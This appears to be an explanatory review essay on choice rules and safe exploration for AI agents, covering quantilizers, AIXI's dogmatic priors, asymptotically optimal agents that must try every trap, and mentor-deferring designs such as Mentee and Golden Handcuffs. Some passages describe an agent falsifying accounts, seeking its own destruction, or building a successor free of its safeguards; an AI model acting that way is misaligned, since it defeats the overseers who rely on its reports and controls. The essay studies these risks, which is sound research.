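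A quantilizer gives up any excellent plan that the base distribution makes very unlikely, and its guarantee weakens over a series of choices. If an agent uses a q of 0.5 at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions could become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It argues that a quantilizer may avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if the base distribution makes that very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's argument therefore helps only if people would rarely hand their own decisions to a maximiser.

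Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the maximiser in all three tasks. They beat simple imitation only in the hopping task, and the advantage was clear only when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour helps, but much weaker evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

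### Choosing for the worst case

An agent that doubts its value function could keep a set of possible ones and choose the option whose lowest score is highest, as in the worst-case rule for moral doubt. If the true function is in the set, the result will be at least as good as that lowest score. (Some learning agents are similarly pessimistic about unfamiliar situations.)

This protection guarantees nothing if the set is so small that it leaves out the true function, and a set that is too large may leave the agent unable to do anything useful. If the council added the sacred-forest candidate to its original two, it would leave the forest alone instead of cutting part of it, however low its credence in the new candidate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an extreme version of this for their robot. If the person knows only that the robot will raise the proxy, and judges it by the worst way it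 might do so, her best choice is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of 0.

Carey shows that quantilizing is the best worst-case choice when the true value function could be the agent's estimate minus any hidden loss that averages at most k under the base distribution. The limit on the loss reflects the idea that people may forget to mention a danger in their instructions but will not often run into it themselves. A quantilizer's worst-case value is then its average estimated utility minus k/q.

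Suppose the estimates in the base distribution range evenly from 0 to 10. The top fraction q averages 10 − 5q, so the guaranteed value is 10 − 5q − k/q. If k is 0.05, the guaranteed value is highest at 9, when q is 0.1. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees only 4.95. A q of 0.01 guarantees the same amount, because the possible hidden loss, k/q, is then 5. If k were 5 or more, the agent could do no better than imitate. To choose q this way, the designers need to know roughly how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does.

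Other sets of value functions favour other rules. If the hidden part of an action's value could be hugely positive but only slightly negative, either maximising or imitating has the best guarantee. If it could be hugely positive or hugely negative, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers the second assumption the most realistic for an AI system with a fully general task, since its actions could have complex effects far into the future. Imitation would then be the safe choice, but a system that imitates people could do little that they cannot already do, except faster.

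## Checking whether an optimal agent achieves its goals

Most of the rules so far tell an agent to choose whatever is best by its own credences and values. An agent could follow such a rule and still fail to get what it wants. Suppose the council is certain that felled trees grow back within a week. Whichever candidate value function it believes, it maximises expected utility by cutting down the whole forest, because it expects to have both the timber and the trees. This choice is consistent with the council's credences and values, but the council will lose its forest because trees don't grow back that quickly.

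The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supports the claim that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, but not the separate claim that the agent tends to achieve its goals.

### Describing an agent as a maximiser

The claim that something maximises expected utility can be almost empty. A rock does so if we give it a utility function that ranks lying still highest, or rolling when something knocks it. We can invent a utility function like this for nearly any object after watching what it does, but the function won't help us predict anything new.

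The description is more informative when we have an independent measure of what the agent gives up, such as money or food. Suppose a villager pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, then another dollar to swap back. She may be irrational, she may have no settled utilities for fruit, or she may not care about money. If we know she cares about money, we can rule out the last explanation.

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, instead starts from success, defining an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A robot hand that solves Rubik's cubes fits this definition because it turns any of 43 quintillion positions into a single one. The rock doesn't fit because it stays wherever someone puts it, so it has as many "targets" as starting points. But a marble that always rolls to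 the bottom of a bowl fits, although it doesn't want anything.

Researchers have tried to connect the two claims by giving every possible course of events both a probability and a utility. A goal is then a set of such courses, and an agent acts by ruling some of them out. They conjectured, but did not prove, that a maximiser steers more reliably towards its goal as it gains options. One obstacle is defining a "small" target. If small means improbable, a target stops being small once we know a capable agent is aiming at it. We could instead use the probability the target would have if the agent were absent, but it is often unclear what the world would then be like.

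### What the axioms do for an agent

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends Completeness, Transitivity and Independence by arguing that agents who violate them can lose money for nothing. Thoma agrees that such losses are irrational but argues that an agent can avoid them without satisfying the axioms.

One of her examples is the self-torturer, invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. He wears a device that causes pain, and each time he turns it up by one setting, he gets some money and feels hardly any difference. He always prefers the next setting to the present one, but he prefers the first setting to the last, which is agony. If he takes every step, he will be willing to pay to go back to the start. He could prevent this by adopting a consistent ranking that puts, say, setting 300 at the top. But he could also keep nearly all his cyclical preferences and refuse to go beyond 300 on this occasion.

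An agent whose preferences are consistent at every moment can still lose money if those preferences change. Suppose a tenant ranks apartment C above B and B above A, so she moves from A to B and then to C. Her ranking then changes, and she now prefers A to C even with a $25 fee. When the rental agency offers her A again for that fee, she accepts and ends up back where she started with $25 less. Both rankings may reflect her desires equally well, because she cares about several features of an apartment and has no exact way to weigh them.

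Because of these cases, Thoma thinks the axioms bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable, both across different sets of options and over time. Many people probably want this, and stability helps anyone who can't foresee later offers. But stability can be restrictive. For example, a self-torturer who settles on setting 300 must refuse setting 301 even if that step is the only one anyone will ever offer him.

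*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a similar argument about Independence. Frieda, who has the kind of preferences Allais described, prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose 89 of 100 tickets pay nothing. If one of the other 11 comes up, she can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She knows she will then want the certain million, so she pays a small fee beforehand to commit herself to the gamble. She could have had the same prospect for free, like the village that ignored small chances and would pay to give up its right to switch.

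Whether Frieda has made a mistake depends on what she cares about. If she values some gambles for their own sake, perhaps because she likes security, she has acted in line with her goals at every point. If she cares only about the money, the fee was a waste. She could have avoided it without giving up her other preferences, by waiting and then taking the gamble even though she would have preferred not to at the time. Caring only about an outcome does not determine how much risk to take for it. A Cookie Monster who wants nothing but cookies could reasonably either give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win him 100 or refuse, though it would probably be unreasonable for him to give up 99.

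In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) describes a rule that would protect agents with cyclical preferences. An agent should never end up with an option X if it prefers some available option Y both to X and to everything that X beats. The tenant with cyclical preferences could then never end up in apartment A with the fee, because she prefers A without the fee both to that option and to everything it beats. But Thoma doubts that preferences between options are the right standard, partly because people usually form them late in their deliberation. If the tenant prefers paying the fee because she has misjudged her desires, satisfying that preference does not benefit her.

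### The toxin puzzle

Some critics claim that people who follow rational choice theory satisfy their preferences less well than they would under some other theory. Their best-known example comes from Gregory Kavka (1983). A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money even if you don't drink. By the afternoon you will know whether you have the money, so drinking would only make you ill. If you expect to act rationally, you expect not to drink, so you cannot form the intention and you don't get the million.

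Kavka accepted this conclusion because he judged each act by what it would bring from then on. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen judge the whole plan instead. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is worth the day of illness it causes, so they think a rational person can do both.

Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, also judges the whole plan, but adds that it matters whether the person is psychologically able to form the intention. He replaces the toxin with a promise to oneself to give back part of the money. Few people could sincerely intend to give back $999,999, but it seems absurd to say that no rational person could intend to give back $1. He concludes that rational choice theory is not self-defeating.

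The $1 case is a good argument that the intention can be rational. It is less convincing about the act, since the agent still gains nothing by giving back the dollar once the million is in the bank. Those who would give it back may be acting out of honesty, which the example is supposed to exclude. A defender of Kavka could also reply that the billionaire is paying people to be irrational, and that missing such a prize is not evidence of bad choices. Still, an agent's success can depend on how others respond to its intentions as well as on what it does.

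### AIXI

An agent that has to learn about the world from scratch also depends heavily on its prior. The standard mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its total reward, giving less weight to later rewards. Since it doesn't know what produces the observations and rewards, it gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate.

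A policy π specifies an action after every possible history. Its value under AIXI's prior is

V(π) = w₁ × V₁(π) + w₂ × V₂(π) + …

Here w₁ is the prior weight of the first environment, and V₁(π) is the reward the policy would earn there on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest V(π), so it is Bayes-optimal by definition, as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) points out. The rewards are part of the environment, so AIXI is uncertain about what earns reward as well as about what will happen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly.

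The prior favours simple environments. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has weight 2⁻ᴷ, so ten more bits reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. But program length depends on the programming language. This matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such limit holds for AIXI.

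### Priors that make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI stick to almost any policy that a computer could carry out. Suppose the council is an AIXI agent. Every year it can harvest part of the forest for a reward of 0.7 or leave the forest alone for a reward of 1. These rewards are the ecosystem candidate's scores divided by ten. The council's prior gives a large weight to a "hell" environment, which behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the council harvests, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the council does anything else. Let ε be a small number, such as 0.01.

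1. The prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)
2. While the council harvests, hell and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can favour either, so the ratio of their weights stays at 1 to ε.
3. If the council leaves the forest alone, it gets 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise. The expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
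4. If the council keeps harvesting, it expects the same reward in both cases. Harvesting is therefore its only optimal action as long as it expects more than ε from it.

When ε is 0.01, leaving the forest unharvested seems to the council to be worth at most 0.0099, compared with about 0.7 for harvesting. The council is acting optimally by its own standards, but it will never try leaving the forest unharvested, so it will never discover that doing so is worth 1.

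The same prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. In a game that rewards correctly predicting the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, AIXI can end up following a policy that is right only a third of the time, while random guesses are right half the time. The threat of hell fails only if AIXI gives no weight to rewards after the next one.

Designers would find it hard to exclude a simple dogma by requiring that short programs translate between their language and a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the standard language on the dogmatic one takes only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the extra length depends mostly on how complicated the standard language and the policy are. The requirement also assumes that designers have already agreed on a standard language.

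Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" works on an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior is based on a programming language in which every program begins with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether to swap the agent's two possible actions at one step. An environment where pressing "cut" cuts the forest therefore has the same weight as one where pressing "cut" leaves it alone. The agent expects the same reward from every policy, so all policies are optimal and its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. This prior is more artificial than the dogmatic one, because its language has no programs of m bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent cares about more than m steps while the language stays the same.

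### Standards of success for all environments

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this weaker standard whatever its prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too.

Avoiding dominated choices rules out no policies when all computable environments are considered. For example, a sensible policy doesn't dominate the policy of burning the forest every spring. At some point in some history, the two policies first choose different actions. Some computable environment leads to this point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that burns the forest and 0 forever to an agent that doesn't. The sensible policy does worse in that environment. The same argument works for any two different policies. Avoiding dominated choices did rule out some bad plans for the council, such as paying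 the timber firm for easier values, because the council was considering only a few possibilities.

These results also affect a well-known measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by V(π), its average reward over all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same language as AIXI, but Leike and Hutter show what can happen if it doesn't:

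- An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior can score as close as we like to the minimum.
- Any AIXI agent scores almost 0 on some version of the measure. Take an environment where its first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever, and give that environment a weight of 0.99. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
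- Any policy that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, gets nearly the top score on some version.

*From AGI to ASI* suggests that the score can in principle rise continuously with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's results if the language is fixed. But two people who choose different languages could disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent.

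Leike and Hutter find a difficulty with each of the other standards they consider.

| Standard for a policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best in the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimal | Every policy meets it |
| Highest average under a prior | Depends on the language |
| Eventually as good as possible in every environment | No policy meets it |
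| Eventually as good as possible in every environment, averaged over time | Some policies meet it, but AIXI does not |

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it may not learn what other actions would bring. In some environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as possible if the agent looks further and further ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can reduce the damage from a bad prior, though exploring too much can be disastrous.

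### Giving AIXI other goals

AIXI pursues reward, but an agent might care about the forest itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history almost determines that history's utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later is always worth more, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

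Another problem is that some of AIXI's hypotheses are incomplete. Each hypothesis is a program that may stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify in advance all the programs that will. Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.5 that the forest will be standing next year and 0.3 that someone will have felled it, leaving 0.2 unassigned. A standing forest is worth 10 and a felled one 4.

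| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The history ends, which is worth 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 | 6.2 |
| Anything could happen, so assume the worst | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 | 7 |
| Ignore it and rescale the rest | 6.2/0.8 | 7.75 |

Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, which requires a utility for histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter think treating it as ignorance is just as natural. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. The resulting expected utility is a Choquet integral.

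The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the payment. The payment at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. If the end of the history means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. But if the missing probability means ignorance about what follows, the worst that can follow is a payment of 1 at every step from then on, because this environment never pays less. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent should prefer it.

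When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values, because death and the worst continuation both add nothing. If all rewards are negative and death adds nothing, the agent has a reason to seek death. Wyeth and Hutter find that the ignorance interpretation makes values easier to approximate by computer in some cases, but they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Neither interpretation would protect the agent from a dogmatic prior.

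### What a successful agent must know

Recent theorems show what an agent must know to achieve its goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent with low enough regret on many different multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. Someone who can see which actions the agent takes for each goal can reconstruct the model from them.

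*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result using bets. Suppose 70% of the seedlings that the council plants on a certain slope survive. An examiner asks the council to bet on whether at most k or more than k of the next ten seedlings will survive, and then to plant them. The examiner repeats the test for every k from 0 to 10. A competent council bets on "more than k" for the seven values from 0 to 6 and on "at most k" for the rest. Nayebi's formula subtracts 1/2 from the number of "more than k" bets and divides the result by the number of seedlings, which gives an estimated survival rate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 seedlings, the estimate would be 0.695.

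An agent that makes some bad bets reveals its knowledge less exactly. Suppose one prediction has a 75% chance of being right and the other has a 25% chance. An agent that always picks the worse one succeeds a third as often as it could, so its regret is 2/3. If it picks the worse one only a fraction w of the time, its regret is 2w/3. Low regret therefore means that the agent rarely makes a bad bet when the odds are clear. One version of Nayebi's bound is

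Average error ≤ 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret + a term that shrinks like 1/n

Here n is the number of attempts in each test. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 0.05.

The tests must involve many attempts, because with a single seedling, a council that knows only that survival is more likely than death will bet as well as one that knows the exact rate. Even a council with a perfect score may not know everything about causes. It might know that 70% of seedlings survive with a fence and 50% without one, but not whether a particular fenced seedling would have died without the fence.

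The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, meets the regret bound on every goal, and never chooses at random. Nayebi requires only low average regret and allows random choices. He also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment must have a memory that distinguishes between pasts that lead to clearly different predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in similar ways. It also reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve, and its error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

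These theorems give the idea of a successful agent more content than the rock's utility function could, because an agent has to know a good deal to pass the tests. But the examiner sets the goals, so a council could pass every test about seedlings and still not know whether it should plant trees or cut them down. Nayebi's result for fully observed environments also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This may be true of a plot of seedlings, which the council can clear and replant, but not of an ancient forest.

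## Exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

Trial and error works only if the agent can recover from its errors. If an agent cuts down an ancient forest to find out what happens, it learns the answer too late to use it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee that it will do well.

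### Doing well eventually

Because of such traps, theorists often ask only that an agent eventually do as well as possible. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. Let V(h) be the expected future reward of the agent's policy after history h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V*(h) be the expected future reward of the best policy after the same history.

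- Strong asymptotic optimality: in every computable environment, V*(h) − V(h) approaches 0 as the history grows longer.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: in every computable environment, the average of V*(h) − V(h) over all steps so far approaches 0.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Suppose the council buys seedlings every week from one of two nurseries, and two-thirds of the seedlings survive from one and a third from the other. If the council uses the worse nursery only in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it does so 1,000 times in the first million weeks, and its average shortfall shrinks toward zero. This schedule still fails the strong standard, because just before each of those weeks the council's plan is worse than the best plan by a fixed amount.

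Both standards compare the agent with the best it can still do. Suppose an ancient forest would have given the council a reward of 1 every year, but the council fells it and every action now yields 0.1 a year. The best policy after the felling also yields 0.1, so the gap is zero and the council counts as optimal. Regret measured from the beginning would be 0.9 a year. Lattimore and Hutter accept that an agent could enter an inescapable "hell" and count as optimal there, and they think this is unavoidable for agents that have to learn in environments with traps.

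They also proved that no policy can meet the strong standard if it never chooses at random. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking the second action many times in a row. It will then fail in a different environment, where taking that action enough times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 forever. Leike and Hutter's conclusion that no policy meets this standard therefore holds only for policies without randomness. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but it explores only about 14 times in the first million steps, so it loses less and less reward by exploring.

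*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, an agent that explores at random and meets the strong standard, provided it doesn't become more and more far-sighted. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Researchers are still designing agents to meet versions of this standard. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* gets within any chosen margin of the best value, but it takes random actions at a constant rate forever. If that rate gives it a 0.5% chance of a fatal action at each step, it has a 99.3% chance of taking one within 1,000 steps.

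### Why such an agent tries everything

Carefully designed agents face this danger too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) proved that for any event E, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. E is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and some plan of fixed length, begun in that situation, always has a chance of at least ε of causing E.

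If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it became unable to destroy itself.

The theorem assumes that there is "no heaven", which means that in the true environment no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the highest reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the future that it cares about. Without this assumption, an agent that was already getting almost the highest possible reward could stop exploring. The proof then runs as follows:

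1. Suppose a situation recurs forever, but the agent tries some plan in it only a finite number of times, say nine.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth trial of the plan, and then gives the highest reward forever.
3. The agent never makes a tenth trial, so it has the same experiences and behaves in the same way in both environments.
4. In the second environment, trying the plan again would be worth 1. The agent's own policy stays below 1 by some margin, because there is no heaven in what it actually experiences. The gap never closes, so the agent is not strongly optimal.
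5. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each trial has at least a chance ε of causing E, the chance of avoiding E for n separate trials is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0.

If ε is 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of avoiding E for 100 trials, and about a 0.004% chance of avoiding it for 1,000. A similar result applies to weakly optimal agents, but only for dangers that remain accessible for a lasting share of the time.

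The standard requires success in every computable environment, so the argument holds even if the agent thinks the reward in step 2 is wildly improbable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says the agent has to explore all the traps "because they might contain hidden treasure". As a child, one of the theorem's three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal.

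The theorem sets no deadline, so an agent of this kind might run safely for a very long time, but the theorem is still a strong reason not to make asymptotic optimality the goal. AIXI does not meet even the weak standard, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a small example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2, while the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, with an even chance that it never switches. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. At the start, there is a one-in-four chance that the second action already gives 1, so trying it once is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the first action. After a failed trial at step 100, another trial is worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up. Giving up seems sensible here, but a dogmatic prior can make AIXI give up for no good reason.

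### Exploring through a mentor

Parents try to let children make only the mistakes they can recover from. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an existing system that its designers trust.

Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount. If it starts with 20 bits of uncertainty, for example, it cannot expect to gain a whole bit on more than 20 occasions. The probability that it hands over control therefore falls towards zero. By the time it rarely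 does so, it can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own policy earned less. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser was always at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor used the traps' locations to avoid them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

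The comparison favoured Mentee, since only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were. Mentee's lead over its mentor is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn from a safe but aimless guide and then outperform that guide. But Mentee is careful only when it explores, so when it acts for itself, it may still misjudge an unfamiliar plan and destroy something.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this with an agent that considers its most probable environments until they cover a fraction β of its credence, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It defers if the mentor might do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of 0. They proved that

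Chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w(E)

Here w(E) is the prior weight of an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no evidence can favor the true environment over this one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking this environment into account and avoids E. The "hell" in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works the same way, but it enforces an arbitrary policy instead of protecting against doing something unprecedented.

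The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it, although a computer must be able to recognise it quickly enough. But β may have to be very close to 1. If w(E) is one in 100,000, keeping the chance below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually matches its mentor, but not how soon.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen proposed an agent with a different kind of pessimism, which they called Golden Handcuffs. The phrase usually refers to pay so generous that an employee is reluctant to leave. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. Otherwise, its planner maximises expected reward as AIXI does.

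Suppose the agent now gets 0.95 at every step and L is 100. A novel plan might raise its reward to 1, but has a probability p of leading to −100 forever. The plan is worth at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

This is more than 0.95 only if p is below 0.05/101, or about 0.0005. The agent therefore rejects the plan if it thinks the chance of disaster is more than about 1 in 2,000. The table gives this limit for other values.

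| Present reward | Highest acceptable risk, L = 0 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The better the agent is doing, the less risk it will accept. The same arithmetic explains why a credence of 0.001 in the sacred-forest candidate decided the council's choice. Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately use this effect, which looked like a flaw in the council's case, to make the agent cautious.

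The agent also hands control to a mentor in two circumstances:

- The best policy available to the planner has an expected value of −1 or less. No policy can really be worth less than 0, so such a low figure means that the agent takes the possibility of −L seriously. If L is 100, a 2% chance of −100 forever is enough.
- The agent explores. At step t, it has a probability of t^(−1/3) of letting a mentor, chosen at random from a given set, take over for a while. This probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

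With a discount of 10% per step, each exploratory period lasts about 23 steps by step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on exploration time is then about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion. The low-value rule applies only a limited number of times, because each ordinary reward is evidence against hypotheses that predicted −L. If L is 100 and the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the rule applies on at most about 69,000 steps on average, however long the agent runs.

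### What the guarantees are worth

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent has sublinear regret against its best mentor. The agent's shortfall at each step is how much better the best mentor's policy would do than the agent's from that point. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T, so the average per step approaches 0.

But the constants in the bound are large. One of its terms is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below T. When L is 100, this term alone exceeds T for more than 200 trillion steps. The agent may learn much faster than that, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

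This kind of regret also compares policies from the agent's present position, just as asymptotic optimality does. An agent in an inescapable trap has no further regret, so protection against traps has to come from the second guarantee, which concerns safety:

If L ≥ 2^(K + C), the planner never causes E before a mentor has caused it.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E from the agent's history, and C is a constant that does not depend on E. The proof again uses hypotheses in which everything stays normal until E happens, and then the reward is −L forever. If E is simple, the agent's other hypotheses need only a short addition to become pessimistic in this way, so the agent gives these versions a fair amount of credence. If L is large enough, causing E has an expected value of −1 or less. The planner then chooses something else, or the mentor takes over if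 nothing better is available.

Each extra bit of complexity in a danger doubles the L that the agent needs. An L of 100 covers only dangers for which K + C is at most 6 bits. If K + C is 30 bits, L must be about a billion, and the regret bound is then uninformative for more than 10⁵⁶ steps. No single choice of L therefore makes both guarantees strong.

The safety guarantee also depends on the mentors. Once a mentor has caused E, the agent may cause it too, although a larger L can delay this. A mentor has to stay safe even when it takes over partway through something the planner started, which may be harder than being safe from the beginning. The theorem does not cover harm that leaves no trace in the agent's history. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

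No computer can calculate the agent's prior exactly. Cohen and Hutter showed how to guard only against events that a computer can recognise quickly, but Ebtekar and Cohen say that the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They hope that neural networks can approximate the agent, but acknowledge that only experiments could show whether the approximation would be both useful and safe.

Plaut and colleagues avoid some of these weaknesses by making stronger assumptions about the environment. Their agent asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike any it has met before, and it assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. They measure regret from the beginning, so falling into a trap counts in full, and they prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. However, their bound on average regret shrinks slowly.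 If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on total regret after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and over four million times as many when n is 10.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can only abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. The paper's regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, so it is most useful when n is small.

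### Doubt about reward and doubt about value

The Golden Handcuffs agent is unsure how much reward it will get but is certain that reward is worth having. This matters because an agent can bring about very bad states if its reward differs even rarely from what its designers want, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025).

The possibility of −L helps when the difference appears in unfamiliar circumstances. Suppose the council's agent earns reward for timber income and discovers that it could falsify the accounts. If no mentor has ever done this and a short program could recognise it, a large enough L will stop the planner from trying it. The agent doesn't need to know that fraud is wrong, only that nobody has done it. Learning doesn't remove this caution, as it can remove deference in the off-switch game, because evidence about familiar actions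 doesn't refute the hypothesis that falsifying the accounts leads to disaster.

This protection does not cover mistakes that the mentor already makes. If the mentor is a forester who fells part of an ancient forest every year, the agent will learn to do so at least as profitably. If the ecosystem candidate is correct, the felling does harm every year, but the agent has no reason to stop because the felling is not new. The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike, so it would reject an untried way of managing the forest that was better on both candidates, unless a mentor tried it first.

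L is therefore a penalty that the designers attach to the unknown, not a measure of how bad an outcome might be on any candidate value function. They could make the agent's reward an average of the human-use and ecosystem scores, so that it took both candidates into account in familiar decisions as well. They would first have to decide how much credence to give each candidate and how many points on one scale equal a point on the other.
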